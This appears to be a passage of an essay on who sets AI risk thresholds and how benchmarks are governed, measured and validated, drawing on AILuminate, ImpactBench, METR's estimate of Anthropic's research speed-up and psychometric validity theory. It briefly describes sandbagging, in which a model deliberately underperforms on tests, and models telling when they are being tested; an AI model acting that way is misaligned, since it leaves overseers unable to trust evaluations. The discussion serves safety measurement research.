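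OpenAI now has two sets of definitions. In May 2026, it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU code, which lists manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework notes that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, and invited public comments. NIST advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn before they select a benchmark, but the guidance is voluntary and leaves that objective to whoever runs the test. Commenters could therefore have more influence on how evaluators carry out a test than on what it measures.

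### Benchmarks that groups build

MLCommons, a consortium best known for benchmarking computer hardware, used a more collective process for AILuminate, a safety benchmark it launched in December 2024. A working group of academics, civil society representatives and technical staff from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed on twelve hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, defamation and unqualified specialist advice. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts, automated judges count the responses that break the group's rules, and the chatbot receives one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

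Most of the grades are relative. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses, but "Very Good" means fewer than half as many violations as a reference system, and "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its responses. The cut-off for "Very Good" is then 1%, so a chatbot that breaks them in 0.8% earns that grade. If the working group switched to a better reference system with a rate of 1%, the cut-off would fall to 0.5% and the same chatbot would be graded "Good". A relative grade shows a buyer how the chatbot compares with others chosen by the working group, which includes people from companies whose models it grades.

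*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) drew on a wider range of sources to measure whether chatbots support or undermine their users' well-being. The team held a two-day workshop, then put out an open call for metrics, aimed particularly at known experts and organisations. Contributors had to define the construct, justify it with evidence, describe a situation that would bring out the behaviour, and write instructions for an AI judge. The team also adapted existing benchmarks, including one on risks to children and nine from the Weval platform. Claude Opus 5 drafted metrics from all this material, and experts on the team revised, merged or removed them.

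The result was 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, of which 460 measure good behaviour and 349 measure harmful behaviour. Each metric has three basic scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and the team ran them all on ten models, for a total of 48,540 simulated conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10). The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. When outside experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases.

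Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that one group may contest another's criteria, and that even people who agree on a construct may disagree about where affirmation becomes flattery. They don't claim that the contributors agreed with one another. They respond by keeping many metrics and letting users inspect them, which postpones the disagreement until someone combines the metrics into a ranking.

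| Measure | Who proposes | Who comments | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's thresholds | Company leadership | The Trust, and readers informally | The company | The Trust can call for review of risk reports |
| Risks in the EU code | Independent chairs | Nearly 1,000 participants | Chairs, then the Commission and member states | Participants, during drafting |
| Thresholds under the EU code | Each developer | Whoever the developer asks | Each developer | The AI Office |
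| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST staff | The public | NIST for the guidance, evaluators for the benchmark | Anyone, during the comment period |
| AILuminate | Working group | Its members | Working group | Its members |
| ImpactBench | Contributors and the team | Internal and outside experts | The team | Anyone, by suggesting changes |

### What experts say about who should decide

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the OECD, invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024. Most of them belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were outside researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some questions.

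| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Participants clearly rejected companies as sole judges. They rejected governments much more mildly, with a response less than halfway from neutral to "somewhat disagree". They were also very worried about conflicts of interest in the process (1.54), and the statement they supported most was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

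Private-sector participants and other stakeholders disagreed about some measures. On average, private-sector participants slightly opposed using training compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Private-sector participants were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify a public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 compared with 1.33). A panel would have to settle these differences, and requiring unanimity would give developers a veto.

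Participants agreed more about who should choose than about how. They wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42), but when Schuett and colleagues asked what should justify a risk threshold, expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. Participants were neutral about basing it on the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. The best-supported basis for a capability threshold was a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to harm (1.05). Using a threat model is closer to causal validity than to conventionalism, because agreeing on a threat model does not make it true.

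The survey itself drew on a fairly narrow group. About 31% of participants lived in the United States and 16% in the United Kingdom, and nearly two-thirds were men. A parallel public consultation attracted only 45 people. The experts gave input from the public a lukewarm 0.66, well below input from academics (1.43) and from the companies (1.12). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have nudged participants towards them.

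### What affected people choose

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people can help define fairness criteria. The 18 participants, none of whom had AI training, considered a simple model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, using a standard German dataset of 1,000 people. They first explained in their own words what would make the model fair. The researchers then showed them eight existing fairness metrics and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that software could check, either with a prototype tool or by writing code on the spot. Each session took about 95 minutes.

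All 18 participants managed the task, and together they produced 47 criteria. Only 15 used a single supplied metric unchanged. Eight combined several metrics, six were new measures of the model's decisions, and 18 were rules about how the model should reach its decisions, such as leaving out gender or giving credit history the most weight. Participants also looked beyond the groups that fairness researchers usually protect. One wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of approval as everyone else with good credit, and another wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25.

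This is good evidence that affected people can define measures that experts might overlook. It provides little evidence about whether they can agree, because each participant worked alone. Some of the criteria are hard to combine. Suppose 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women have good credit, and a model classifies all of them correctly. It approves every creditworthy man and woman, so it satisfies a metric called equal opportunity. But it approves 70% of men and 50% of women overall, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Participants used both metrics. A group that wanted one verdict on this model would have to choose between them or trade one off against the other.

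Ten of the criteria only barred the model from using certain information. A developer can meet such a rule by deleting the gender column, but the model may still reject more women if other columns, such as job type, correlate with gender. If the participants cared about the decisions as well as the procedure, their own criterion could mislead them.

Luo and colleagues recruited their 18 participants through a university's public postings and social media, and 12 of them had already had a loan approved. People whom lenders routinely refuse might have chosen differently.

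### Is a developer's choice an agreement?

A company that writes its own thresholds hasn't obtained the agreement that stakeholder conventionalism requires. Most users have never seen the thresholds, so using the product is weak evidence of consent, and a pathogen might also kill people who don't use it. The history of Anthropic's policy also suggests that its thresholds are closer to announcements than to agreements. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to meet its full recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. People who had relied on the earlier commitment had no vote on the change. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

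Anthropic more or less accepts this. In its policy, it writes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It also suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work in the meantime.

Technical standards have long relied on agreement for their authority. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and policies for handling opposing views. In other industries, evaluators test products against a standard after it has been agreed. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI evaluations are given similar authority without that agreement. Companies release evaluations first, the paper says, often with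 little consultation, and policymakers treat them as if they were agreed standards. Because there is so little consensus on which evaluation to use, a company can also pick one that suits it.

The EU code and AILuminate are partial counterexamples, since in both cases a range of parties settled a list of hazards before anyone issued a verdict. AILuminate also resembles the groups of private firms that Abdu and Jacobs describe in their history. Around the 1980s, these groups began to write standards faster by skipping the wider deliberation, and they represented a narrower set of interests. A defender of developers could reply that speed matters more in AI, where a threshold may be out of date before a formal committee has voted on it. That is a fair reason for a developer to choose a provisional measure, but it doesn't mean that stakeholders have agreed to the measure. Abdu and Jacobs do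 not think formal standards would solve the problem either, because industry can dominate committees too. They want public deliberation about the goals of an evaluation, and they want it to involve experts in the relevant harm as well as in AI.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, go further and call current benchmarking an avoidable structural injustice. They mean that ordinary, often well-meant choices add up to harm, and that powerful organisations could change the system but don't. They take the idea of powerlessness from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, and define it as taking part without authority over the terms. Someone who votes for the better of two chatbot answers on a public website takes part in an evaluation but has no say in what the votes are used for. Most of the commenters in the procedures above are in the same position.

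One objection is that anyone can publish a benchmark. The reply is that few benchmarks become influential, and well-funded institutions make most of those that do. The strongest example given is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for its creation, but the public learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

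A second objection is that a self-interested party can still choose a good measure. OpenAI's funding did not make the mathematics problems any easier, and a bioweapons test written by a developer might predict misuse better than one from a balanced committee. Causal validity depends on how the test works, so who wrote it is at most a reason to check it more carefully. But outsiders need access to the test and the model to check, and the developer usually controls both. Even someone who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to want a fairer procedure.

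Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where diverse groups can contest evaluations, and they want those evaluations to be local, specific to a use and repeated over time. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey also wanted more parties involved, but they favoured internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14). Local evaluations and harmonised thresholds are hard to combine, because a shared measure may fit some groups less well.

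## Measurability, comparability and locality as limits on the choice

Stakeholders who agree about what worries them still need a metric that evaluators can use. A threshold for dangerous hacking skill is of little use if nobody can test for the skill, if two laboratories test different things under the same name, or if the test omits the software that the people at risk rely on. Requiring measurability, comparability and locality excludes metrics with these faults, but each requirement also excludes some metrics that stakeholders have good reason to want, and a change that helps with one can make another harder to meet.

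### What measurability leaves out

OpenAI has made measurability a formal condition for tracking a dangerous capability. When it announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it listed five criteria: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A capability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and OpenAI puts risks it cannot yet evaluate well into separate "Research Categories". One of these is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Leaving sandbagging without a threshold is awkward because a model that sandbags could make a tracked capability look weaker than it is.

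Version 2 still seems to be in force, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, applies the framework to the company's Astra model and links to the 2025 update. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this since early August, and because the skill is measurable, the company could check its suspicion with more evaluations before deciding.

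But the framework did not cover everything OpenAI was worried about that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as its developers intend. Behaving as intended is a propensity, which evaluators will struggle to measure if the model can tell when it is being tested.

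In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. This is a good objection because a danger can be just as serious when nobody has a test for it. OpenAI could reply that if nobody can measure whether a threshold has been crossed, the threshold will either never trigger anything or trigger whenever the company finds it convenient. Using measurability to decide which risks get a numerical threshold is consistent with both points, as long as the other risks still get staff and money.

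Measurability also depends on cost. Suppose a test has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and the evaluators want two specialists to attempt every task for comparison with the model. That is 3,200 hours of work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour. Testing more capable models requires longer tasks, so the cost rises as the results become more important.

Testing can be risky too. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI temporarily stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It now monitors every evaluation in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

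Benchmark designers appear to favour what is easy to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 as tests for risks that people already understood, with triggers fixed in advance. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. In 143, the model gets one message and gives one reply, so these benchmarks would miss a chatbot that behaves well at first but starts behaving unsafely after an hour of pressure. Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

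### A speed-up that is hard to measure

AI's acceleration of AI research matters a great deal because it could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. It is also very hard to measure, since an evaluator has to estimate how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI, which nobody observes.

Asking the researchers is easy but unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to them (METR, 2026). A controlled experiment would be better in principle, but many developers now refuse to join one because they would have to do some of their work without AI. If AI helps those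 developers most, the experiment will understate the speed-up.

METR later tried a different approach with much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a small team that worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

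| METR's calculation | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when other developers are included: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

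Anthropic's research threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress. Both ranges in the table contain 2, so the measurement cannot show whether the company has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 1.4, the whole confidence interval would have been above it. Stakeholders can change a threshold more easily than evaluators can make a measurement more precise, and the precision evaluators need depends on where the threshold is.

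The wording of the threshold also determines whether AI's share of the acceleration has to be measured. METR guesses that this share is about 80%, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Anthropic counts any doubling whose causes plausibly include automation, so it does not have to measure AI's share. This makes the threshold easier to apply, but it also means that a doubling that came mostly from something else can count.

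The public mostly cannot check what METR could measure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if acceleration is the danger. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A developer can therefore measure some quantities that an invited evaluator can measure only partly and other stakeholders cannot measure at all.

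The same uncertainty gave Anthropic latitude in how it described its own position. In August, its public risk report described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a stronger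 view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when waiting for a clear measurement might mean acting too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to dispute than a test result, particularly when they cannot see the data behind it.

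### One name for several measurements

Comparability problems are easy to overlook when a metric has a familiar name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks with the exact definitions of their metrics, and found that benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements.

| Shared name | Benchmark | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GuardEval | Classifying a prompt correctly |
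| Accuracy | SimpleQA | Answering a short factual question correctly |
| Accuracy | RuLES | Following an explicit rule |
| Safety score | NESSiE | Not leaking forbidden information |
| Safety score | CASTLE | Being safe for the particular user, with equal weights |
| Safety score | MedSafetyBench | Being safe in medical settings, with unequal weights |

If a model scores 90% on SimpleQA and 80% on RuLES, the 10-point gap doesn't measure how much better it is at facts than at rules, because the two tests have different tasks and may differ in difficulty. Attack success rates are also hard to compare, because some benchmarks count every successful attack, while others count each strategy once. Suppose testers make 1,000 attacks using 100 strategies, and 200 attacks succeed, all from the same 10 strategies. The success rate is 20% by attacks and 10% by strategies.

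Reporting two properties separately can also hide how often a model satisfies both. NESSiE gives a model paired cases, one in which it should withhold information and one in which it should provide it. If a model passes 80 of 100 withholding cases and 80 of the 100 matching cases, it passes both halves of between 60 and 80 pairs, depending on how many of its failures fall in the same pairs. A model that refuses everything would pass every withholding case but no complete pair. NESSiE's joint score shows this failure, but an evaluator cannot compare that score with another benchmark's plain safety score.

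Solanke does not count how many metrics share a name but differ in meaning, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. The proposed remedy is a standard record for each metric, listing its exact meaning, who or what judges the answers, and how the scores are combined. This would stop readers from comparing metrics that measure different things, but benchmark designers would still have to accept the same definition before their results could be compared.

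Designers could anchor their definitions to something outside the benchmark, much as Celsius anchors temperature to the freezing point of water. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of their 210 benchmarks (38%) explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or societal standard. Even those 79 may not be comparable, since one may follow a medical code and another a company's usage policy. Severity is anchored less often, since only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where the levels lie.

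Laboratories can compare results only if they run the same test, but sharing a test can make it less valid. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed a benchmark developer who considers a prompt valid only until he shares it, because AI companies will soon collect it as training data. He therefore estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. An evaluator can keep the prompts secret, but then everyone else must trust that evaluator to run the test.

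### Fitting the measure to a place

The standard of locality makes much of the field doubtful outside the English-speaking world, since 165 of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue are only in English. People in different settings also ask different questions, so the same failure rate can matter much more in one setting than in another.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for this with a simple formula:

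estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on the topic

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual prompts, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 15.2%, about seven times apart. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content, roughly 800 times as many. (The published table has about 1,200 for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs. That entry and the one for violence look as if they may have been swapped.)

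A counselling service for teenagers would get a very different mix of queries, so it would have to redo the calculation with its own mix. It would also have to weigh severity, because one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds of crude stories. These adjustments would make the number more useful to the service but less useful for comparing models across services.

A clearer example in the same paper is a trial benchmark on mental health for teenagers in the United States. For suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the "Good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because Yu and colleagues assumed that many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health department deciding where to intervene first might reasonably use the burden, but a parent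 choosing between the two chatbots should use the response quality, because the number of other teenagers using a chatbot does not affect how well it responds to their child.

### When raters disagree

People from different groups may judge the same response differently. Most benchmarks need a single label, so designers have to decide what to do about disagreement. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, some of whom saw disagreement as an obstacle. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and he held group discussions and several rounds of rating to bring his experts closer together. Others saw disagreement as information about a subject on which people really differ. One pointed out that stereotypes familiar in the West may not be the same elsewhere, and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of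 views.

Both attitudes can be right about different items. Suppose 50 people from each of two groups rate two chatbot responses, and 60 of the 100 raters call each response harmful. Those 60 include 30 people from each group for the first response, but 48 from one group and 12 from the other for the second. Clearer instructions might well settle the disagreement over the first response, but for the second they could just teach one group to give the other's answer. A designer who keeps only items with at least 80% agreement would drop both, which would make the benchmark more reliable but remove the cases that the two groups most need to discuss.

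Yu and colleagues similarly write that systematic disagreement between demographic groups is "signal, not noise". That is probably too broad as a general rule. One group may recognise a slur that the other has never heard, and explaining the word could then remove much of the disagreement. The pattern of disagreement shows a designer where to investigate, but someone still has to ask the raters for their reasons.

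Five interviews are very little evidence about how common either attitude is. If 55% of all benchmark developers held some view, five chosen at random would all hold it about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so even a unanimous answer would be compatible with a narrow majority. Li and colleagues also recruited these five through professional contacts and social media, not at random, and people may describe their own work flatteringly. The interviews do show that both attitudes exist among people who build benchmarks, which is enough for the argument here.

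Yu and colleagues report that 94% of safety benchmarks, 198 in all, acknowledge uncertainty of some kind, usually in a disclaimer. This includes unstable model outputs and sampling error as well as doubts about the evaluators. Li and colleagues cite the figure more narrowly, as the share of benchmarks that disclose uncertainty about their labels. It is not evidence that raters disagree in 94% of benchmarks.

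Meanings also change over time. Li and colleagues point to hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary shift in ways a fixed dataset cannot capture. The questions people ask change too, and one developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Yet only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. The others lacked the time, the data or any sign that people were using their benchmarks. The industry developers relied instead on internal tests that draw on user logs, feedback and simulated attacks. Companies can update such tests as local needs change, but they rarely share them, so outsiders cannot compare the results.

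Updating a public test makes its scores harder to compare with old ones. An evaluator can partly correct for this by running both versions on the same models to find the average difference, as Artificial Analysis did for its hallucination test. Adjusting scores by that difference works well if the revision makes the questions harder, but not if it changes what the test measures, for example by redefining hate speech.

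### One chatbot in two languages

Comparability and locality can conflict even with honest evaluators and plenty of money. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot gives harmful responses more often in Swahili than in English. It could translate a set of English prompts and apply the same rules to both sets of answers. Or it could ask speakers of each language to write prompts and rules that reflect the harms they actually face. These are invented results:

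| Test | Harmful responses in English | Harmful responses in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts, translated | 5% | 6% |
| Prompts and rules written by each group | 5% | 18% |

The translated test suggests that the chatbot is about equally safe in both languages. But its fraud prompts all involve bank cards, and the Swahili speakers worry more about messages from people posing as mobile-money agents. Their own test fits their lives better because it includes such messages. However, the regulator cannot conclude from it that the chatbot is more than three times as harmful in Swahili, because the Swahili group may have written harder prompts or stricter rules.

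Bilingual raters could help to separate these explanations. Suppose they apply the English rules to the responses from the Swahili group's test and find 10% of them harmful. The Swahili group's stricter rules then account for 8 of the 13 percentage points between 5% and 18%. The other 5 points could come from harder prompts or from worse behaviour by the chatbot. The regulator still has to choose whose rules to use in the headline figure. Using the English rules for both groups would deny Swahili speakers a say over what counts as harm, but using each group's own rules would make the two figures impossible to compare.

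A test with half shared and half local prompts is a reasonable compromise if the regulator reports the results for each half separately. Averaging them would give 5% for English and 12% for Swahili, and the comparison would again depend partly on the local prompts.

### Can the limits pick a single metric?

Measurability, comparability and locality can eliminate a metric, but usually only after stakeholders decide how strict each limit should be. If the regulator insists that every language group get identical prompts and rules, only the translated test qualifies out of the three. If it insists that each group write all of its own prompts, only the local test does. Without such a minimum, neither of these two tests eliminates the other, because the translated test is better on comparability and the local test is better on locality. The limits can eliminate a metric without anyone weighing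 them against each other only when another metric is at least as good on all three and better on at least one.

Often several metrics are measurable, comparable and local, as the competing hallucination rates are. Sometimes no metric strictly meets all three requirements, as with the acceleration of AI research, and stakeholders must either accept a rough estimate or leave an important danger unmeasured.

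A metric is not necessarily good because it is the only one left after applying the three limits. Suppose a hospital that works in one language wants a cheap measure of chatbot safety, and someone proposes counting how often each chatbot apologises. Software can count the apologies at almost no cost, every laboratory can use the same list of phrases, and hospital staff can choose the phrases they consider polite. The proposal could easily do better than a difficult medical test on measurability, comparability and locality, but the chatbot that apologises most could still give a nurse the wrong dose.

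## What causal validity requires

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set two conditions for a valid test: the attribute it measures must exist, and variations in that attribute must cause variations in the results. Counting apologies as a measure of chatbot safety fails the second condition, because a chatbot can become more likely to give a nurse the wrong dose without apologising any more or less.

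### A real property that changes the score

A test can fail either condition. "Cyber capability" might be a loose label for largely unrelated skills, such as spotting flaws in code and writing convincing scam emails. There would then be no single property to measure, even if every task were realistic. Or the skill might be real but have no effect on the score, as when a model refuses every hacking task and scores zero regardless of its skill.

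Causal validity requires more than a correlation between a test's scores and the property it is meant to measure. Newer models tend to do better on hacking tests, so their scores correlate with their release dates, but the tests don't measure release dates.

Taken literally, the definition is a yes-or-no condition that doesn't cover accuracy, so a test with five hacking tasks could be valid and still be too noisy to use. The definition also sets no minimum strength for the causal effect. If the tasks come with long instructions in English, differences in reading skill will cause some of the differences in scores, and the hacking test will also count as a valid test of reading. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the property in the test's name accounts for most of the variation in scores, which the definition doesn't require.

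Borsboom and his co-authors also conclude that validation research should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores. For a hacking test, this means looking at how the model got its answers. A model that finds a flaw by analysing the program gets the same mark as one that remembers a published solution, but only the first model's mark depends on the skill the evaluator cares about.

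In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that when a measurement model describes differences between people, its causal claims do not apply to the individual person. The same caution makes sense for AI. Even if general knowledge explains why some AI models beat others on a hacking test, teaching one model more facts might not make it a better hacker. To find out, a developer would have to train the model on those facts and compare it with a copy saved beforehand.

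### Defining a construct by its relations

Psychologists were once much warier of talking about causes. Eronen, who writes about psychological measurement, attributes this largely to logical positivism, a philosophical movement that distrusted claims about things nobody could observe. The most influential account of validity from that period, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), relies on laws and correlations rather than causes. Cronbach and Meehl write that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they call a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws can be statistical, and at least some must involve things people can observe.

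Their main example is a test that might measure how prone students are to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That result alone would also fit a test of academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety fits this whole pattern better than ambition does.

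Cronbach and Meehl also use the network to explain how a measure can become more trusted than the judgement it was first checked against. People first trusted mercury thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. The thermometer then gave more regular results than touch, for example when people measured melting points, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. People now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with touch. An AI test could likewise begin by matching experts' opinions and later give good reason to overrule them.

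In this account, validity comes in degrees. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in creativity scores, excluding random error, has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that needs some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%, and the true share would be between 36% and 84%. An evaluator can use ranges like this to compare two tests, which a verdict of "valid" alone does not allow.

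Unlike Borsboom, Cronbach and Meehl make validation depend partly on agreement. They write that public validation is impossible unless a construct's users accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test fails and the second that it works. The same problem will arise if some people use "honesty" to mean never stating a falsehood and others think it also requires volunteering awkward facts. But even with agreement, Cronbach and Meehl would withdraw a claim after repeated negative results.

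The network account's weakness is that several properties can fit the same correlations. This is a serious problem for AI because newer models tend to be better at many things at once. Suppose a hacking test correlates 0.9 with both a coding test and a translation test across twenty models. The hacking scores could then reflect only the models' general quality, so the correlation with coding may not support the hacking test. Coaching gives a better check. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching raises a pupil's test score but not the pupil's performance at school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A developer could similarly train a model on practice questions and see whether it improves at anything except the test.

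### Judging interpretations and uses

Other validity theorists think it is a mistake to call a test itself valid. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores. The same hallucination test could then support a claim about trivia but not a decision about a hospital ward.

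Messick describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the property, as when a test of medical accuracy has no questions about doses. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the property affects the scores. Difficult wording can lower the scores of people who know the subject but read poorly, and having seen the material before can raise scores. Both faults are common in AI tests, and both would worry someone who accepts the causal definition.

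The real disagreement is over consequences. Messick considers the social effects of using a test when judging its validity, but he distinguishes harm caused by a faulty test from harm caused by an accurate one. If a developer loses customers because a test correctly finds that its model is dangerous, Messick would call the loss a matter of social policy. The loss is evidence of a measurement problem if the model failed only because the test's instructions were confusing.

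Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this approach into a procedure. Evaluators write out the claims that lead from the responses to the decision, then check whether each is plausible. A hospital might claim that the test answers show how often a chatbot guesses, that it guesses about as often when nurses use it, and that this rate makes it too risky for the wards. Borsboom's definition applies mainly to the first claim. The second is that the result generalises, and the third depends on how much risk the hospital will accept.

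In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are incompatible concerns that theorists have wrongly put under one name. Separating them seems right for AI safety. A hospital needs answers to both questions, but if a single verdict covers both, a policy's popularity can distort how good the measurement looks. Kane's chain remains useful even if only its first link is called validity, because a true claim about a test can still be a poor reason for a decision.

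### Does the causal account demand too much of language models?

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that evaluators of language models should return to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. Freiesleben accepts that realism about reasoning may be defensible for humans, because human reasoning plausibly has some connection to biological and cognitive mechanisms. But he thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to reason, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Anyone who uses the causal account has to show that the capability exists, and he thinks nobody has done so. He considers three replies.

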